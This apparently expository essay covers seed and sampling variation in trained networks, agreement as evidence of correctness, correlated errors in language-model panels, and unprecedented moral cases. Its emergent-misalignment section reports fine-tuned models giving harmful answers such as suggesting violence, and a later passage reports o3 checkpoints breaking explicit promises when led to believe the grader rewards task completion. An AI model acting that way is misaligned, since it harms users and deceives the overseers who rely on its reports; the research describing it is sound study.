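Language models introduce another kind of randomness, because they usually choose each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. If the network gives token i a score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is called the temperature. At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token, and a higher temperature makes the others more likely. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, two independent answers from it will disagree in 48% of cases, even without retraining.

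Experimenters can measure the variation from output sampling by asking one trained model the same question many times. To measure the effect of the seed, they have to retrain on the same data with new seeds and either set the temperature to zero or average over many answers. The effect of the data sample is harder to isolate, because new examples from the same source may contain different information but also disturb the whole training run, much as a new seed does. Separating these two effects requires training with several seeds on each sample.

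*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows how the effects of different sources of randomness can overlap. In models with 300 million weights, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied. If the two variances added, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105, but the measured value was 0.0082. Each estimate comes from just five models, so the comparison is rough. The result fits the earlier finding that any small change near the start of training can produce a different final model.

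Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the effects of both seed and output sampling. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of ordinary instructions and answers with no safety content. They repeated each pairing of model and collection with five seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and gave each saved version 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score was the share of these requests that the model fulfilled.

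Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama models that differed only in their seed ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. The paper presents this range as an example of what happens at a temperature of 0.7, where output sampling adds to the variation from training. With 440 requests and an average near 0.78, output sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of at most about two points. Five models that differed only by this noise would typically span less than five points, about half the observed span of nine. However, this span is the widest of 20 such comparisons at that temperature, so it probably overstates the usual effect of the seed.

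A newer study avoids the complication by always taking the highest-scoring token. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 20 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They built five new sets of training data to try to improve accuracy, then retrained one configuration with three seeds. Two runs scored 76.2% and 76.4%, and the third scored 68.7%. This gap was larger than any of the differences they had been trying to explain.

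The weak run's accuracy on logic problems was 36%, compared with 54% and 56% for the others, and it failed to put its answer in the requested form 41% of the time. All three runs still reasoned in Greek almost without exception, which was the behavior the fine-tuning was meant to produce. The seed had a large effect on accuracy but none that the researchers could detect on the use of Greek. For a test of 1,000 questions, the usual margin of error is about 3.4 points, but this excludes variation between training runs and reflects only the choice of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per method to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points.

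### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It suggested, for example, violence as a way to make money quickly. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code or on flawed code presented as educational.

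The training examples fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to behave harmfully in general. If the seed determined which rule a model learned, we would expect some runs to misbehave only in code and others to misbehave everywhere.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with two seeds each. For every model and seed, they fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. Another language model rated the copies' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy in the five models where the difference was statistically significant for at least one seed. Asterisks mark the significant differences.

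| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the effect as consistent in two models and inconsistent in three. But a significant result with one seed and a nonsignificant result with the other do not establish that the effect differs between seeds. The effect was larger in the base version of DeepSeek with its first seed than in Qwen3-235B with either seed, yet they count Qwen3-235B as consistent and the DeepSeek model as inconsistent. The seed seems to have changed the strength of the effect more than whether it occurred.

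Larger models were more susceptible to this unintended generalization, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect. The misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had learned most of the coding task, so stopping early often prevented it. The best stopping point depended on the seed. With one seed, Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24, when it had learned 97% of the task, but with the other seed the last safe checkpoint was step 12, when it had learned 75%.

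Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for fine-tuned models that had learned the narrow task equally well without the broad misbehavior. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The differences were small and shrank as the researchers sampled more answers, which is what we would expect if they were mostly noise.

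This suggests that training from that starting point usually leads to the broad rule, and not just in an unlucky run. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the broad solution more efficient and stable than the narrow one, which would explain why training usually leads there. Their own search used one model and one type of advice, and it varied the schedules but not the seeds, so a rare seed could still lead to the narrow rule.

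Details of the data that have nothing to do with whether the advice is good, such as the length of the answers, can also change the result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved when the bad advice returned. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again.

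Measurement adds uncertainty. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen after the fact, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues and colleagues found that two fine-tuned models can have nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but misbehave in different ways. They used eight models and 13 sets of training data but only one seed for each combination, so they cannot separate the effect of the data from chance variation between runs.

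### How often researchers have retrained models of each size

A few runs can reveal large, common differences but not rare ones. If a behavior appears in none of n runs, it could still occur in as many as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of all runs, at 95% confidence. The table applies this formula to the main retraining studies.

| Study | Weights | Runs differing by seed | Possible rate of an unseen behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
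| Pretrained from scratch | | | |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | 10 at each size | Up to 26% |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 billion | 3 for each of 25 data sets | Up to 63% for one data set |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 1.3 billion | 8 | Up to 31% |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Up to 26% |
| Fine-tuned only | | | |
| Fraser and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion | 5 | Up to 45% |
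| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 20 to 36 billion | 3 | Up to 63% |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Up to 671 billion | 2 | Up to 78% |

The 7-billion-weight models were versions of Meta's Llama 2. Van der Wal and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that these models remain unreleased, so other researchers cannot run new stress tests on them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) adds results from three seeds at 3 billion weights. The training method it studies helped in every category of task with all three seeds, but a measure of how well the models could repeat earlier text improved with only two.

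Ten runs give a reasonable estimate of how much average performance varies, so the evidence is fairly good for models with up to 410 million weights. Three runs are too few, because if scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the value calculated from them. None of these studies repeated the pretraining of a model with more than 7 billion weights.

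A different kind of evidence suggests that training leaves important questions open in much more capable models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that does what its developers want will behave identically to one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward.

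To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on invented documents. Some documents implied that the grader rewards honesty, and others that it rewards finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied a reward for finishing, and 9% when they implied a reward for honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader. All the versions came from the same line of training, so the experiment cannot show whether a run with another seed would have developed the same tendency.

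## When does agreement between runs show that they are right?

Someone who needs an answer from a network could train several copies with different seeds and trust the answer if they all give it. This is attractive for unfamiliar inputs because it requires no answer key. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, since all 100 copies of BERT were wrong on the same 526 sentence pairs. But for some networks, how often runs disagree is a surprisingly good guide to how often they are wrong.

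### Disagreement as an estimate of error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same photographs with different seeds, then counted how often each pair disagreed on new photographs. This disagreement rate was close to the test error, the share of new photographs that a single classifier gets wrong.

The disagreement rate does not have to match the error rate. Two networks that each get 10% of photographs wrong could disagree on anywhere from 0% of them, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they get entirely different photographs wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal had already found that the two rates were close for networks trained on separate data sets. Jiang and colleagues found that networks disagree only slightly less when they share their training data, though we would expect a much larger drop.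 The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and training images | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement also tracked the small changes in error from changing a network's width or depth. A developer with many unlabeled photographs could therefore train two networks, count their disagreements, and roughly estimate their error rate.

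### Why the two rates can be equal

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. A very large set of runs is calibrated if the share of runs that give an answer matches how often that answer is correct. For example, across all the cases in which 70% of runs give a certain answer, that answer should be correct in 70% of those cases.

Two randomly chosen runs both answer k with probability p_k(x)², so their expected disagreement is

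E[1 − Σ p_k(x)²]

A randomly chosen run gives the correct answer, y, with probability p_y(x), so its expected error is

E[1 − p_y(x)]

To compare these, consider how much each answer k contributes to expected accuracy, E[p_y(x)]. It contributes p_k(x) when k is correct and nothing otherwise. Under calibration, an answer that a share p_k of runs give is correct with probability p_k, so its average contribution is p_k × p_k. Adding up the answers gives

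E[p_y(x)] = E[Σ p_k(x)²]

and the two rates are equal.

If 90% of runs answer A and 10% answer B on each input in a group, two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the runs are calibrated, A is correct on 90% of these inputs and B on the other 10%. A run errs with probability 0.1 when A is correct and 0.9 when B is correct, so the average error rate is also 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

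Disagreement equals error across the group, but not for any single input in it, where the error is either 10% or 90%. Jiang and colleagues report that in real networks, too, many inputs have more disagreement than error, many others have less, and the differences largely cancel out. A disagreement rate therefore estimates how many answers in a large collection are wrong, but doesn't identify which ones.

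### When calibration fails

Suppose the split is still 90–10 but A is correct on only 60% of the inputs. The error rises to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, while disagreement remains 0.18. The gap between error and disagreement can be largest when every run answers A. Disagreement is then zero, so calibration requires A to be correct every time. If the correct answer is always B, the error is 100%, and more runs would give the same wrong answer.

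The experiments described earlier allow a rough check of the equality on other networks.

| Networks and test | Disagreement between two runs | Error of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan's fully trained networks, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 6% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet | 16% | 24% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 51% | 74% |
| BiT, ordinary ImageNet | 6% | 14% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 25% | 48% |
| BERT, MNLI | 7% | 16% |

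Disagreement matches error closely for the CIFAR-10 networks but poorly for the others. It is about two-thirds of the error for ResNet-50 and about half or less for BiT and BERT, whose runs all began with the same pretrained weights. An estimate of BERT's error on familiar sentences based on disagreement would be less than half the true figure.

Pretraining does not always have this effect. Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. The match was often closer than for networks trained from scratch. But nobody could have identified the three exceptions from the disagreement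 rates alone.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theory is circular. Their shorter proof shows that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the runs' combined confidence predicts. To know whether that prediction is accurate on a new kind of data, we have to measure calibration on that data. This requires correct labels, and if we had those we could measure the error directly.

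The theory would still be useful if calibration measured on familiar data carried over to new data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Even on familiar photographs, calibration worsened as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more. It was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. So calibration was least reliable where a developer would most want to estimate the error.

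Kirsch and Gal object mainly to the explanation. In the same experiment, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which they say the calibration measures don't explain. Jiang and colleagues accept that checking calibration needs labels, and they added this caveat to their paper after seeing a draft of the critique. They suggest that we can perhaps assume calibration on familiar data, but the BERT figures show that this is unsafe for networks fine-tuned from a shared starting point.

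### Estimating accuracy on unfamiliar data

A later method avoids assuming that disagreement equals error. It uses the straight line that often relates models' accuracy on unfamiliar data to their accuracy on familiar data after a probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹. Baek and colleagues found that when such a line exists, agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line:

Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

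Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement) + b

A developer can measure agreement without labels, and so can estimate a and b from the second equation and use them in the first. Suppose the estimates from pairs of networks are a = 1 and b = −1. A pair that agrees on 84% of familiar inputs then agrees on only 50% of unfamiliar ones, and a network with 97.7% accuracy on familiar inputs should have about 84% accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

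In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether agreement between runs predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data when the models are fine-tuned from one pretrained network. When the runs began with different random weights in the final layer, agreement and accuracy followed the same line. When they differed only in the order of the training examples, or in which examples they received, the networks agreed too much on unfamiliar data, making their accuracy look higher than it was.

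For classifiers built on CLIP, a pretrained image model, the estimates of accuracy on corrupted photographs were off by an average of 15% of the true value with random final layers and 37% when only the order of the data varied. The difference was smaller when the researchers fine-tuned every layer of a language model, with average errors of about 12% and 15%, respectively, on one set of unfamiliar sentences. Ensembles that also included models with different pretraining estimated accuracy on those sentences to within about 3%.

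The method needs labels for the familiar data, and the points for agreement must lie close to a straight line, so Saxena and colleagues excluded data sets with a weak fit from their main comparison. On medical images from unfamiliar laboratories, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. The method was also unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning. Saxena and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee for their findings and advise against relying on the method alone.

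Even where the estimate works, it is an average over many inputs. A network could have 84% accuracy on a collection of unfamiliar questions but get every question of one type wrong, as most BERT copies nearly did with passive sentences.

### The jury theorem

People who trust a unanimous verdict often have a different argument in mind, which is that several judges are unlikely to make the same mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, made this precise in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, M, choose between two answers, and each is independently correct with probability p. A majority is correct with probability

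P = Σ C(M, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than M/2

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from M. If p = 0.7, a majority of three voters is correct 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always. Condorcet's jury theorem states that whenever p is greater than one-half, adding voters makes the majority more reliable, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

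The theorem requires the voters' errors to be statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that errors may not be independent even when voters do not influence one another. Voters who never meet can still share evidence, concepts and methods, and anything that misleads one is then likely to mislead others. Separate training runs do not influence one another either, but they share training data, network type, loss function and sometimes starting weights.

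### How much 100 runs are worth

We can measure what shared errors cost. Score each run 1 if it is wrong on an input and 0 if it is right, and suppose that these scores have variance σ² and that any two runs' scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the average score of N runs is

(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For independent runs, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/N. The effective number of runs is the number of independent runs whose average would vary as much:

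N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, then 100 runs give an N_eff of 100/50.5, equivalent to about two independent runs. Adding more runs hardly helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, because the equality between disagreement and error implies a correlation near that level or higher when errors are rare. Two runs disagree whenever only one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 6% of inputs and each is wrong on 6%, each can be the only one wrong on at most 3%. Both must then be wrong on at least 3%, so when one run errs, the other also errs at least half the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.36% of inputs. Even the networks whose disagreement best predicts their error therefore share many of their mistakes.

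The same reasoning gives a minimum correlation between the errors of BERT copies. Two copies disagreed on 6.9% of familiar sentence pairs and each was wrong on about 16%, so both were wrong on at least 12.5%. The correlation is therefore at least 0.74, and all 100 copies are worth fewer than 1.4 independent ones. Mistakes in MNLI's answer key inflate the correlation somewhat, because a wrong label can make every copy appear wrong.

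The effective number does not determine how often a majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates majority accuracy by treating the number of correct votes as normally distributed:

P ≈ Φ((p − ½)/√(p(1 − p)/N_eff))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 runs with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 73%, barely better than one run.

But the same correlation can arise in a way that makes a majority much more accurate. Suppose that all 100 runs give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half, and that each run is right 70% of the time on both halves. The correlation is again 0.5, but the majority is now right on about 85% of questions, because it is almost always right when the runs are independent. Independent runs are practically never unanimous, so when all 100 runs agree, their answer is right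 only 70% of the time, and the majority answer in a split vote is more likely to be right. Real questions will rarely divide so neatly, but the example shows that knowing the correlation and the number of votes is not enough to decide how far to trust unanimity.

### Jurors who share evidence

In earlier models of dependent voters, jurors follow an opinion leader or belong to the same school of thought. As such a jury grows, its probability of being right generally still approaches certainty if the correlations are not too high. Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that when jurors share the same evidence, this probability approaches a limit below certainty.

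In Condorcet's model, the defendant's guilt or innocence affects each vote directly, as if every juror had a separate clue. In Dietrich and List's model, guilt or innocence affects the evidence presented in court, and this shared evidence affects all the votes. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror considers the same misleading hair. Someone who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit should expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the evidence is probably misleading.

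Dietrich and List define the ideal vote as the one a perfect interpreter of the evidence would cast, and assume that each juror is more likely than not to cast it. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal vote. The majority's probability of being correct therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and each juror interprets it ideally 80% of the time. One juror is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, because misinterpreting misleading evidence gives the right verdict. The majority of a huge jury is correct 90% of the time. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, even a unanimous guilty verdict from a million jurors would leave a 10% chance of innocence, so a court that requires 95% certainty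 could not convict on such evidence, however many jurors it added.

For trained networks, the shared evidence is the training data. If we fix the data and training procedure and draw each seed independently, the runs are independent, and each has the same probability, q, of answering a given question correctly. As we add runs, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right if q is above one-half and nearly certain to be wrong if q is below it. A large sample therefore shows which answers this training setup tends to produce, but we need other evidence about the right answer to know whether q is high or low. For the 50 seeds that all failed to learn the tree rule for forming questions, q was at or near zero on the sentences that required the rule.

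Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters are independent and competent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between these two assumptions. Voters are independent only if we hold fixed every influence they share. But in some of the circumstances we would then hold fixed, such as when witnesses seem honest but lie, voters are more likely to be wrong than right, so they are not competent.

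Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The theorem allows for questions on which voters are usually wrong. It assumes only that, across questions, a voter's chance of being right is above one-half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one-half by that amount. This may be reasonable for jurors across ordinary criminal trials. Whether it is reasonable for networks depends on which questions we ask, and we have little reason to assume it if we deliberately choose unfamiliar ones.

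### Agreement about what the data leave open

Runs can agree on a wrong answer when the evidence is misleading, but also when it favors no answer. In the two-weight model, for example, the two features are equal in every training example. Suppose 100 runs start from the same pretrained weights, (0.3, −0.2), and differ only in the order of their training examples. The order makes no difference in this model, so every run ends at (0.75, 0.25).

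On the input (1, −1), all 100 runs output 0.5. If we count a positive output as "yes" and a negative one as "no", they all answer yes. The training data provide no reason to prefer yes. If the shared starting weights had been (−0.4, 0.6), all 100 runs would have answered no.

Slightly randomizing the starting weights might not reveal the problem. If each weight varied around its pretrained value with a standard deviation of 0.05, the outputs would center on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A negative output would be about seven standard deviations below the mean, so the runs would almost certainly still be unanimous. Starting weights drawn from a wide range around zero would instead produce about equal numbers of yes and no answers.

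An ideal interpreter of the evidence would suspend judgment on (1, −1), but networks trained to choose an answer usually choose one, and their agreement reflects how similar their starting points were. This may partly explain why Saxena and colleagues found too much agreement among runs that shared their initial weights and differed only in data order. Varying the pretraining seed as well, as in the reward-model ensembles, is a stronger test.

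### Shared errors across language models

If copies of one model share too many errors, consulting models from different companies might help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

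Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. They note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Researchers have since calculated effective numbers for panels of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences are related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. It reports only the correlation, so the effective number in the table's last row was calculated from that correlation using the formula.

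| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: ten judges, from five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*: GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Some correlation between forecasts is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But that applies to people too, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

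Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges from the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model, using identical methods but different seeds. The correlation between the two judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, depending on the prompt, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in that group. Adding the second seed increased the group's effective number by only 0.11. This is just one pair of runs, but it suggests that a new seed provides less independent evidence than a different model of similar ability.

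In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models' errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42 on average) as within the same company (0.40). Faulty answer keys may explain part of this correlation. If two models are each marked wrong on 8% of questions, and the same bad labels account for 3 of those 8 percentage points, the measured correlation would be about 0.36 even if the models' real errors were independent. Adding label errors barely changed Hossain and colleagues' estimate for the small open models, but those models made so many real mistakes that a few bad labels would hardly matter.

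Greater independence does not always make a panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the small models made different mistakes, and the effective number of independent models rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made more mistakes, and the majority of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models in the table.

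A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not show which model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

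Voting can still help when the voters' errors differ enough. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) made three classifiers from one language model by varying the examples and context it received, then used them to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The classifiers often made the same mistakes, but between 24% and 30% of each one's errors were unique to it. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier.

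In Kohli's results, the average judge was right about 68% of the time. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and that answer was right on 290 of them (91%). Unanimity was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, though much weaker than agreement among nine independent judges, which would make the answer nearly certain. On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but did not all give the same answer.

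Kohli could calculate these odds because 100 people had labeled each pair, and the "right" answer was the one most of them chose. Applying the ten-to-one figure to another kind of question assumes that models share errors there at a similar rate. Checking this requires labeled examples of the new kind, and there are none for unprecedented moral cases.

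## What makes a moral case unprecedented?

A moral case is unprecedented if earlier verdicts don't settle it. A difference from earlier cases isn't enough, because the people and circumstances always differ, and if every difference counted, precedent would never help anyone. Earlier verdicts often settle a case even when it looks strange.

Suppose a criminal uses software to imitate a young man's voice, then phones his grandmother and asks her for bail money. This is an old wrong committed with new technology. The caller lies to get money from someone who would refuse if she knew the truth, and any plausible rule against swindling people by letter also covers this call. A trained system might still get the case wrong, just as image classifiers fail on pixelated photographs, but that would be an ordinary mistake because the right answer is already known.

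A case is unprecedented when it separates morally relevant features that had always occurred together. Until doctors could transfer an embryo made from one woman's egg to another woman, whoever gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. People who thought that a mother has a special claim to raise her child never had to decide whether the claim came from genes or from pregnancy. If the first woman to carry another woman's genetic child and the genetic mother had both wanted to raise it, past judgments about mothers would have supported either of them.

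A case is also unprecedented when it has a morally relevant feature that no earlier case had. Suppose a computer program has experiences like a person's, and somebody deletes one of two identical copies while the other keeps running. No human victim has ever left behind an exact duplicate, so we can't learn from earlier verdicts on killing how much the other copy's survival matters. We could also describe the case as one where a life ends without the loss of a personality, two things that used to happen together, but the precedents would still leave the verdict open.

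### Consent and harm

The two-weight model becomes a very simple moral learner if its inputs represent consent and harm. Let x₁ be 1 if everyone affected consented and −1 otherwise. Let x₂ be 1 if the act harmed nobody and −1 otherwise. A positive output means "permissible" and a negative output means "impermissible".

In every training case, consent and the absence of harm occur together, so a rule based on either one fits the verdicts. The table uses two of the earlier runs, which ended with weights of (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1).

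| Case | Consent | Harmless | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend lends you a coat (training) | 1 | 1 | 1, permissible | 1, permissible |
| A mugger injures a stranger (training) | −1 | −1 | −1, impermissible | −1, impermissible |
| Two adults agree to a bare-knuckle fight | 1 | −1 | 0.5, permissible | −1, impermissible |
| A neighbor secretly borrows a bicycle and returns it undamaged | −1 | 1 | −0.5, impermissible | 1, permissible |

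The first run gives consent three times as much weight as harm, while the second gives consent no weight. They disagree about both new cases, in opposite directions, and the training data is consistent with both runs.

A feature absent from training has a similar effect. Suppose a third input records whether a copy of the victim survives, and is 0 in every training case. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on this third input stays at its random starting value. For deleting one of two copies without consent, a model whose weight starts at 1.4 outputs 0.4 ("permissible"), while one whose weight starts at 0.2 outputs −0.8 ("impermissible").

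A penalty on large weights would shrink the unused weight to zero, so every run would treat the deletion like an ordinary killing. But the view that a surviving copy makes no difference is a substantive moral position, and no precedent supports it.

### What the model leaves out

People often consent to harm, such as boxing injuries or the pain of a tattoo. The fight in the table is therefore unprecedented only for a learner whose earlier cases all resemble the coat and the mugging. Whether a case is unprecedented depends on which cases the learner has already seen.

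Besides labeled cases, language models also learn from stated principles and long arguments about what to do when consent and harm conflict. A principle can settle a case even when the training text contains no similar example. In the two-weight model, the statement that only consent matters would set the second weight to zero and leave (1, 0) as the only perfect solution.

But the text also includes people who reject that principle, so a model could learn to follow either side. Railton (2020) also points out in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that applying a principle takes a great deal of ethical understanding, for example to decide what counts as a harm in a particular situation. Two systems could accept the same principle and still disagree about the fight because they learned different ideas of harm.

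Children don't learn morality from labeled cases alone either. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that adults mostly tell them the rules, and that children then work out how far each rule extends using a kind of statistical inference called the size principle. When several nested hypotheses are consistent with the evidence, the smallest is the most probable. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains this with a game. A friend has dice with between 6 and 10 sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, getting a number below 6 each time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the rolls are (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one.

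In the two-feature example, the size principle favors the narrowest prohibition that covers the known wrongs, which is a ban on harming people without their consent. Under that ban, the fight and the secret bicycle loan would both be permissible. A learner that used the principle would not have to choose between prohibitions at random.

However, the inference depends on how the examples arose. If the friend had mentioned only the rolls below 6, we could learn nothing about the die from a long run of low numbers. Similarly, if consented harms have occurred and nobody objected, their absence from a list of known wrongs is evidence that people permit them. In an unprecedented case, such harms have never occurred, so their absence is not evidence of this. May also notes that the evidence children get is mainly what their parents or society treat as a violation, which is not necessarily a good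 guide to ethics.

People also extend a new rule using expectations that its examples did not supply, such as those they formed while learning other rules. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act based rules*, participants who had learned three rules about consequences expected a new rule to be about consequences too. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants learned new moral rules from corrections and kept applying them without feedback. But when a rule conflicted with maximizing utility, they chose the option with the greater utility.

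People can also change their moral views by noticing inconsistencies. May suggests that many Americans came to accept same-sex relationships because they could not consistently respect their own daughter's relationship while rejecting others like it. The two-weight model has no way to compare its verdicts. Consistency could settle some cases that the model leaves to chance, but only if the learner can tell which cases are relevantly alike. This is hard to tell for the fight, which resembles a coat loan in one respect and a mugging in another.

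### Agreement on ordinary cases

The writer Scott Alexander applies a similar idea to whole moral outlooks in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). The title refers to a statistical pattern in which, for example, people with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. The word "strength" works for most comparisons, but it doesn't make clear which of two very strong people is stronger when they excel at different things.

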